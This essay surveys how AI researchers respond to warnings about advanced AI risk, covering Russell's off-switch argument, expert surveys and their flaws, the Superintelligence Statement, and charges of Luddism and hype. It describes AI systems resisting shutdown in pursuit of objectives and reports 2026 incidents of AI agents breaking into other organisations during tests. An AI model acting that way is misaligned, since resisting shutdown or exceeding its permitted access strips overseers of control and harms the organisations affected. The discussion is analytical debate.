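# How AI Researchers Should Respond to Concern About the Risks of Their Own Systems

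## The concern, and how AI researchers have answered it

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause large-scale or irreversible harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems escape human control. The idea is about as old as the field, and some of the best-known warnings have come from people who helped build the field. In response, some AI researchers deny that the risk is real or say it is too far off to matter. Some take the warnings as an attack on their work. Others work to reduce the risk, and still others want development to slow down or stop.

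### What the concern is

When ordinary software goes wrong, somebody notices, switches it off and repairs it. The worry about advanced AI is that people might be unable to do this with a system that is more capable than they are and pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a well-known account of how this could happen in an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, developers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises for it. Nobody can write down everything that people value, so the objective leaves things out, and a very capable machine may sacrifice whatever is missing.

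People also cannot count on being able to switch the machine off. A machine that plans ahead will work out that it cannot reach its objective once it is off, so preventing the shutdown becomes a step towards the objective, whatever that is. For this argument to hold, the machine must plan well enough to anticipate its operators, but it need not fear death or want power.

A few terms recur throughout the debate. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI systems of its time. *Recursive self-improvement*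 would mean AI systems doing the research to build more capable successors, which then do the same. It worries people because it could leave little time to find and fix a misaligned system.

Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what its user asks, but the user means harm. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses four possible causes of catastrophe from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Malicious use covers cases such as terrorists designing a pathogen with AI help, while "rogue AI" covers systems that their makers cannot control. The other two are competitive pressure, which can push companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, and failures inside organisations, such as a leak or a theft. The categories overlap because competition and careless organisations make both misuse and loss of control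 more likely.

AI can already cause discrimination, invade people's privacy and damage workers' rights, and people can still change or withdraw the systems responsible. Someone can care about both these harms and loss of control, but the camps focused on each often compete for attention and money.

### From Turing to the 2023 statement

Russell quotes Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, as saying that even if people could keep intelligent machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Russell also counts Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the mathematician I. J. Good among those who raised concerns.

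For decades AI researchers did little about these warnings. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), interview notes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers Russell's account of why. He had run a workshop in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture" and got the impression that most people in the field had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had since looked at the risks and concluded mainly that the technology was too distant to worry about yet. Russell attributed the inaction partly to the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem and partly to defensiveness, since researchers with a deep stake in the benefits of AI sometimes took talk of risk for technophobia.

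Later in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a detailed case for taking the risk seriously, and the replies, which Russell collects in his article, became a public dispute. According to a report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start work on a remedy depends on how long it will take as well as on how far off the danger is, and that nobody who spotted an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to act.

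Other researchers doubted that machines would ever have a reason to turn on people. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. Russell has the stronger argument, at least against the argument as LeCun put it, because the reasoning about the off switch derives self-preservation from the machine's objective and needs no instinct. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a harder objection. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell agrees that a machine may understand this, but says it may still have no goal that takes people's objections into account. Bostrom calls the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more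 or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to certain addresses as it gets better at driving.

Some replies attacked the people who gave the warning. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the entrepreneur Elon Musk that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI made a similar argument in 2016. Russell is a party to this dispute and chose the quotations, so his article is better evidence of which replies people gave than of how many researchers agreed with them.

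By 2023, leading AI researchers were raising the alarm themselves. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that year calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The statement was a single sentence with no mechanism, probability or remedy, so signers did not commit themselves to a pause, a law or even a view of how the harm would come about.

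### Russell's position in four claims

Russell ended his 2019 article by asking AI researchers to give up "tribal name-calling" and take on the problem. His position comes apart into four claims:

1. A warning about the risks of AI is not opposition to AI.
2. Safety engineering consists of such warnings: people point to ways in which a system could fail, and then find ways to prevent them.
3. The risks of advanced AI are "neither minimal nor insuperable".
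4. The AI community must "own the risks" and work to mitigate them.

One can accept some of these points and reject others. The point that a warning is not opposition is about what people mean when they warn, and it would hold even if the risk turned out to be zero. The point about safety engineering is about how other industries work, and Russell uses nuclear power as his example.

Russell's most important claim is that the risks are "neither minimal nor insuperable", and it is disputed from both sides. Sceptics such as LeCun think he overrates the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think he underrates it. Their 2025 book argues that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Russell spends nearly the whole article answering the sceptics. He answers the pessimists only with a direction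 for research, which is to replace machines that optimise a fixed objective with something better, and he limits his claim to the risks "to the extent that we understand them".

"Not insuperable" is also a weaker claim than "manageable". A risk is *manageable* if known, affordable measures can bring it below a stated level and there is evidence that they have done so. A problem can be solvable in principle even if nobody yet has such measures.

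*Owning a risk* means accepting that it arises from one's own work and helping to measure, disclose and reduce it. Russell demands this of the AI community as a whole. He does not say how to divide the responsibility among individual researchers, their employers and the wider field, or whether it could ever require them to stop their work.

### Where researchers stand now

The longest-running evidence on researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, in December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of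 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.

The "10% chance" often quoted in public debate is the median answer from this 2024 round; the mean was 18.3%. The general question concerned the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that Kauk reproduces from the 2023 round. People who quote the figure tend to change the question. Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking to the Washington State broadcaster TVW, gave the median view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covers futures in which people survive without power, and it sets no deadline and no condition about whether development continues. Portfolio also reports the survey researchers' caution that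 even experts may judge an unprecedented event badly.

Respondents disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the December 2024 round, so a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher. The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the change in the median doesn't show that alarm doubled. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If most people answer such questions in round numbers, a small shift of opinion could have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

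Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and nobody knows how their views differ from those of the people who did. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. AI Impacts suspects that the sample has too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it used to find people to invite.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier laboratories. Some laboratory staff have given their own estimates in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)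 reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the frontier developer Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. His figure is close to the survey median, but it is one person's estimate of a narrower event within a fixed period. Kauk also obtained a median of 10% when he put the survey question to 241 language models. He thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, so the matching figure adds no independent support.

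Critics have also objected to the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the 2023 round and reported the complaint that speculation about the future crowds out work on discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI Impacts replies in the *FAQ* on its methods that it used four different questions in 2023 and that the medians were close, at 5% for most and 10% for one. This addresses the suspicion that a single odd phrasing produced the result, but not the suspicion that any question about extinction prompts people to think of it.

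An open-ended question avoids that problem. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team coded thousands of free-text answers by hand and found researchers' worries to be more varied and more immediate than extinction. Portfolio, apparently describing the same work, reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person may give extinction a 10% chance and still name disinformation first. More of AI Impacts' own respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread (83%) than in a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

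Despite their concern, researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global speed of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current speed. They agreed more about research, with 72% in favour of more work on AI safety.

A newer and much smaller poll leans towards caution. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. In the poll, 39.2% chose slowing frontier development, a separate 15.7% chose a temporary halt, and 25.5% would keep the present pace. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* led with the "nearly 40%" who want to slow development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic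 risk*, wrote that more than half favour slowing or stopping it, which matches the 54.9% in the first two groups combined. "Stopping" here means a temporary halt, and no option in Playtech's account amounts to a permanent ban.

Even a random sample of about a hundred answers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the majority is uncertain. The poll also cannot show a trend since December 2024, because Cybernews surveyed different people and asked a different question. Its respondents most often named human misuse as the greatest risk of the next ten years (37.9%), followed by structural effects such as the concentration of power (28.2%), then misalignment (20.4%).

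The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause, before 2050, either human extinction or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three professors of mathematics at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a further group declined to give a number because too little is known. A median leaves out the people who declined. Their answer may be the most defensible, but it doesn't settle what to do in the meantime.

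For most of this history the dispute was about machines that nobody had built. It became practical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test and without its researchers' knowledge. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Recognizing unauthorized access doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction, and staff at these companies had to decide how to respond. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

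## Telling a warning from opposition to AI

Two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Donald Trump dismissed people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). If Trump was right, AI researchers could treat the warnings as merely a political attack on their field. People inside the field have made similar accusations for about ten years, and at least one of them later conceded some points.

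### The charge of Luddism

Russell quotes Oren Etzioni comparing Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk's warnings to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. Etzioni argues that when people do not know how a new technology will affect their livelihoods and sense of self, "our fearful minds fill in the details". He also complains that predictions of doom "often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

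The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave an annual Luddite Award. In announcing the nominees, ITIF (2015) described "neo-Luddites" as people who want a world largely free of risk, innovation and uncontrolled change. The public chose among ten nominees, and "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse won with 27% of the vote. Yet ITIF (2016) quoted its president, Robert Atkinson, as saying that Musk and Hawking were of course not Luddites, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. Atkinson objected that talk of "summoning the demon" would frighten policymakers and the public and so reduce support for research. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, an ACM Ubiquity blog post, calls the exercise "dumb" and reports that the previous award went to American states that stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers.

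In July 2017, just after Elon Musk had called for swift government regulation of AI, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg about Musk's fears during a live broadcast. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’* (Lui, 2017) reported that Zuckerberg found such "naysayers" irresponsible. A longer transcript in IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* shows that he first said he found people who argue for "slowing down the process of building AI" questionable, then immediately described them as "arguing against AI", which led to his line about safer cars. He also agreed that developers have to be careful about what they build and how people will use it, which is close to what many of the people he was criticising wanted.

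These accusations need separate answers. Etzioni's comparison with the weavers is about why people give warnings, and Russell answers it by listing people who have given them, including Turing, Wiener, Good, Marvin Minsky and Bill Gates. Ignorance of computing can't plausibly explain any of their warnings. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* gives a longer list, limited to prestigious researchers. Such lists refute the charge of ignorance, but they don't show that the warnings are true.

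Warnings could have the effects Atkinson describes even if everyone who gives them loves technology. But the evidence gives his prediction little support. In September 2026 the companies whose leaders met at the White House were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Investment might have grown faster without the warnings, but it's hard to argue that they left the field short of money.

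### The exchange over Etzioni's survey

In 2016 the dispute moved to what AI researchers believed. Etzioni wanted to refute the expert surveys that Nick Bostrom had cited in *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf that March. The fellows read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and chose when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied (41%).

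| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| It will never arrive | 25% |

Etzioni published these figures in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He drew that conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the respondents thought superintelligence was either impossible or too remote to consider.

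That autumn Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, wrote a reply with Russell, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when people expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it was a threat, and that a person can expect it in 40 years and still be very worried about it. Russell, who was worried, had ticked "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni had counted his answer as a lack of concern. Etzioni would have counted Bostrom as unconcerned too, since Bostrom had written that the dates in his own surveys were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

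Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked about harm. He surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would have a bad effect on humanity. Dafoe and Russell go a little too far when they present this as the opposite of Etzioni's headline. Their figure combines two answers, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", so it does not show that half of these researchers saw a 15% chance of catastrophe. The two surveys' results barely differed on dates. Dafoe and Russell's more detailed comparison found the results similar, according to a note by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked and Dafoe was an associate.

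Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that researchers should avoid personal attacks and judge claims about risk by data. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not withdraw his reading of the 67.5%, and he said he and his critics still differed on many details.

Their remaining disagreement was mostly about urgency. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a timescale of 50 or 100 years, and Bostrom never claimed that superintelligence was imminent. Etzioni later addressed this in an article on how to tell whether AI is about to destroy civilisation. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his warning signs, which include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that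 formulate their own learning problems. People can dispute the signs, but the article was a much better contribution than the survey because Etzioni committed in advance to evidence that would change his mind.

### What Russell's two arguments prove

Russell thinks the complaint that warnings about AI neglect its benefits is "precisely backwards". His first reason is that nobody would be trying to build advanced AI if it had no potential benefits, so there would be no danger. Anyone who takes the risk seriously must therefore already believe that AI will be very useful for something.

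Russell's argument counts against Etzioni's claim that people who give warnings overlook the benefits, but it does not show that they think the benefits are worth the risks. It is also weaker than it looks, because people may build a technology because they expect it to benefit themselves. A company may expect profits, or an army an advantage over its rivals, from a system that leaves everyone else worse off. So someone can accept Russell's premise and still oppose the project.

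His second reason is that there will be no benefits if people fail to mitigate the risks. He points to nuclear power, whose growth collapsed after a few catastrophic accidents. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because AI already helps people while many of its risks remain unsolved. It is more plausible for risks large enough to wipe out the gains, and in those cases it gives every supporter of AI a selfish reason to want safety work.

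But this argument also leaves open what to do if nobody knows how to mitigate the risk. Someone who believes mitigation is feasible will conclude that developers should do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares can accept the same premise, add that present methods cannot make superhuman AI safe, and conclude that nobody should build it. Russell's two arguments establish that a person can warn about AI and support it, as Russell does, but some warnings may still be opposition. Nuclear safety engineers are not "against electricity", as Russell's question implies, but some of the people who talk about meltdowns do want to close the plants.

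### How to read a warning

The simplest way to tell whether a warning is opposition to AI is to look at what its author wants people to do. The author may be asking for more safety work, a slower pace across the field, an end to one project, a ban on a class of systems, or the rejection of AI altogether. It also helps to know which systems the request covers and when it would no longer apply. Tone is a poor guide, since a very frightening text may end with a modest request.

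The 2023 statement on extinction risk is a warning rather than opposition to AI, since its signatories asked only that reducing the risk be a priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

In his 2019 article, Russell demands more of researchers than the article's reputation suggests. He calls machines that optimise a fixed objective "simply bad engineering", which amounts to telling researchers who build them to stop and do something else. But he wants the field to succeed, and his objection is to how AI is built.

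In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, with safety standards coordinated by democratic governments and negotiations with countries such as China. Zuckerberg once equated arguing for "slowing down" with being "against AI", and by that reasoning Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, would be an opponent of AI.

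Stopping a single project is less controversial than it sounds. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a harsh critic of Amodei's essay, wrote that if a company's unreleased models were scary enough to justify slowing down, "I support your decision to be responsible". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further, reportedly arguing that if laboratories insist that they cannot control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Huang does not believe in the danger, so he probably meant this as a challenge to the laboratories, but as a conditional demand it is more drastic than anything Amodei proposed.

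#### The Superintelligence Statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the hardest text to classify as either a warning or opposition to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published this open letter on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 70,000 people have signed it.

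The signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, Russell, says in the organiser's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause campaigners wanted in 2023. A third, the blogger thezvi, stresses the words "For Now" in the title of his post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Reporters mostly called it a conditional ban, as in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

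The reporters' reading is better, because a prohibition with conditions for lifting it is still a prohibition until someone meets them. Russell's gloss also leaves out half of the conditions, because public buy-in is not a safety measure. Even if a laboratory convinced every scientist that its system was safe, it would still have to wait for the public. Nobody has the facts yet to say how long the ban would last. Someone who expects a solution in ten years would be supporting a delay. The same sentence amounts to a permanent ban for people who accept the risk but doubt that anyone can make AI safe at all, whom Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls "AI safety skeptics".

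The statement does oppose a class of systems, and researchers whose employer has set out to build superintelligence are not being "tribal" if they read it as opposition to their main project. But it does not reject AI as a whole. Its opening sentence is about the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring, and one signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, wants people to "rapidly" develop powerful tools for curing diseases.

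However, the border between the permitted tools and the forbidden systems is unclear. The statement covers systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release refers to "most" cognitive tasks. A system could reach the lower threshold years before the higher one, so a developer would need to know which one the ban used.

The campaign's figures also need careful reading. The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But people who did not choose the status quo may want something else or have no view.

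#### When the warning does come from an opponent

Researchers should keep listening to people who want a ban, because what people want is separate from whether their claims are true. If a campaigner for a ban says that developers cannot verify what goals a model has, a developer can answer by showing how to verify them or by admitting that the campaigner is right. Pointing out that the campaigner dislikes the company doesn't address the claim.

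Motive does matter when outsiders cannot check testimony, such as an insider's account of an unreleased model. The remedy is to ask for details. Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, did so after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), he said that "we don't know enough about the cage the beast was in". To judge the risk, he wanted to know what access, permissions and safeguards the systems had. He noted that in Anthropic's own later analysis, the alarming behaviour depended heavily on the tools researchers had given the model and how they had set up the experiment. His sceptical response would be just as useful if the report had come from someone who wanted to close both companies.

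### The suspicion of hype and self-interest

By 2026 the best-known people warning about AI ran AI companies, which made it awkward to accuse them of Luddism, so their critics began to question their motives instead. In January, Huang said that company heads who ask governments for more regulation have "deeply conflicted" intentions, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*. He also repeated Atkinson's earlier worry that fear discourages investment, and added that the lost investment would have made AI safer.

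Huang was blunter in September, when he claimed there is "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He also accused the people giving the warnings of acting irresponsibly and from hidden motives. But he conceded that safety concerns are legitimate and that companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification. "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", he said. Amodei could say the same, though they disagree about how fast that is. Nobody has evidence to justify a probability of exactly zero, but Huang's figure applies only to the next few years, and many people who worry about AI would also give a low number for so short a period.

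Trump called the warnings "a hoax". On 29 September he promised to "never stifle the growth" of a technology he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, but on the same day he and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews. He is right that a slower pace means slower growth while it lasts, but calling this stifling relies on the disputed assumption that the growth would otherwise go well.

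The accounts of what the companies are really after do not fit together:

- Sacks sees "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. He adds that the companies also fear liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.
- Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He took it that nobody would do this sincerely.
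- Huang thinks that the companies want relief from the laws that already apply to them.

The same rules can hardly both bankrupt the leading companies and entrench them. Each account might fit some proposal, and reading the proposal would show whether it does. If Huang is right, someone should be able to point to the clause that waives liability. The test for capture is who would bear the cost. Outside evaluation is likely to cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so a rule could protect incumbents even if the people who proposed it were sincere. This is the most serious version of the objection, and it is a reason to design rules with care, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

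People on both sides of the debate also have financial interests. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world by selling the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models, and a slowdown would threaten that business. Yampolskiy compares AI companies that play down risk with tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. But people who work on AI safety have an interest too, since they depend on others taking the danger seriously. Dismissing every claim made by someone with a financial interest would rule out almost everyone. And commercial motives cannot explain the warnings of people like Turing and Wiener, who had nothing to sell, or a campaign by Yudkowsky and Soares that would put the frontier developers out of their present business.

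Yann LeCun's version of the objection is less personal. He thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. This is also a serious warning about AI, but nobody calls him an opponent of AI for giving it.

Several of the researchers UW News interviewed shared, to some degree, the suspicion that a company is advertising its product's power whenever it calls the product dangerous. Ryan Calo, who teaches law and information science, wondered whether OpenAI had disclosed its incident to look as formidable as Anthropic, though he also found the behaviour concerning. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, thought the incident was a failure to apply standard safeguards and auditing that people had sensationalised as "AI risk". Her explanation makes the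 incident less mysterious but hardly less of a warning to the laboratories, because they had left out the safeguards.

People in opposite camps call fears about AI a distraction. Huang says the fears are "not grounded on science", while critics such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru argue that big laboratories spread them to draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Chirag Shah, another of the Washington researchers, partly agrees with Gebru but also takes the security threats seriously, and he sees no contradiction in that. *Why Worry?*, published by the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023, takes a similar position. Its editors grant that the language models of the time did not live up to the hype and that nobody should believe in the risk just because company heads do. They are afraid because models had grown more capable with more computing power for a decade, and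 they see no reason why human intelligence should be the limit. They say they also worry about privacy, inequality and jobs.

A person can hold both concerns, as Shah and the editors do, and still find that newspapers and governments have time for only one. Finding out whether talk of extinction displaces work on discrimination or workers' rights requires data on where attention and money go.

### Why researchers dismiss warnings

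Russell suspects the explanation is tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" against what look like attacks on AI. His evidence is the AI100 report, which called superhuman robots probably impossible without giving an argument. He finds it odd that AI researchers would defend their field by predicting that it will never reach its goal. Tribalism would explain the prediction, but it could also be a careless sentence in a long report.

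Yampolskiy (2021) gives a fuller account in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He groups sceptics by why he thinks they are wrong. Some have no training in the field, and some are what he calls "wrong experts", people who know how to build AI but have not studied its safety. He compares them to experts on cement, who do not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. Others have not read the literature or know only weak versions of the arguments, some belong to organisations whose work is to question claims, and some have careers and shares that depend on unobstructed development. He also sorts their objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. He lists insults used against people who worry about AI, including "technopanic", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies".

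Yampolskiy's classification is a useful checklist, but he has already decided who is right. He defines sceptics as people who doubt the consensus of the AI safety community, and he borrows the label "denier" from the dispute over climate change. People who joined that community because they were worried will naturally agree that there is something to worry about. He classes the claim that most AI researchers are not worried as a biased objection, although surveys can test it. To his credit, he accepts that the evidence is weaker for future superintelligent systems than for existing ones, because nobody can test the future systems yet.

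Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the idea that sceptics do not know the literature. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements.

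Many respondents did not know the safety terms. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard of it but knew no more. This is the tendency of goal-directed systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is, so it covers the off-switch argument that Russell relies on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and 33% for the alignment problem. Field's abstract overstates the first result by saying that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

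Respondents who knew terms such as "scalable oversight" worried more. Of those familiar with that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, which means that either one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, who knew the terms and were worried about the risks they worked on. People can also grasp an argument without knowing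 its name. About half of the respondents (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them did not know the term.

Field also tested whether reading about AI risk would change people's opinions. He randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, including an excerpt from Russell, an alarming scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Participants read for only five minutes and only 87 reached the final part of the survey, so this does not refute the idea that ignorance is to blame. It does suggest that giving sceptics an article will do little to change their minds.

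For a field that argues about loyalty, the most useful finding may be that few respondents saw safety work as an obstacle. Only 17% agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time, and respondents in industry disagreed more strongly than academics did. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents thought the risks were overstated but still believed researchers should be concerned about them.

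## What the comparison with nuclear safety supports

Russell and Allan Dafoe often compare AI with nuclear power to make three arguments. They warn against betting that a technology will never work, defend the safety engineers who study how it could go wrong, and tell the AI industry that accidents would be bad for business. The nuclear record supports the second argument well but gives weaker support to the other two.

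### Rutherford, Szilard and the moonshine forecast

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Dafoe and Russell point out that less than 24 hours later the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and the nucleus releases two or more neutrons, which then hit other nuclei. Dafoe and Russell conclude that it is better "to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it".

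A cable from London in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) confirms the date of the speech. The date Szilard conceived of the chain reaction is less certain. According to the American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction*, it was 12 September, and he had read about the speech in *The Times* earlier that day. Szilard later remembered only that it was around the time of the meeting, in August, September or October.

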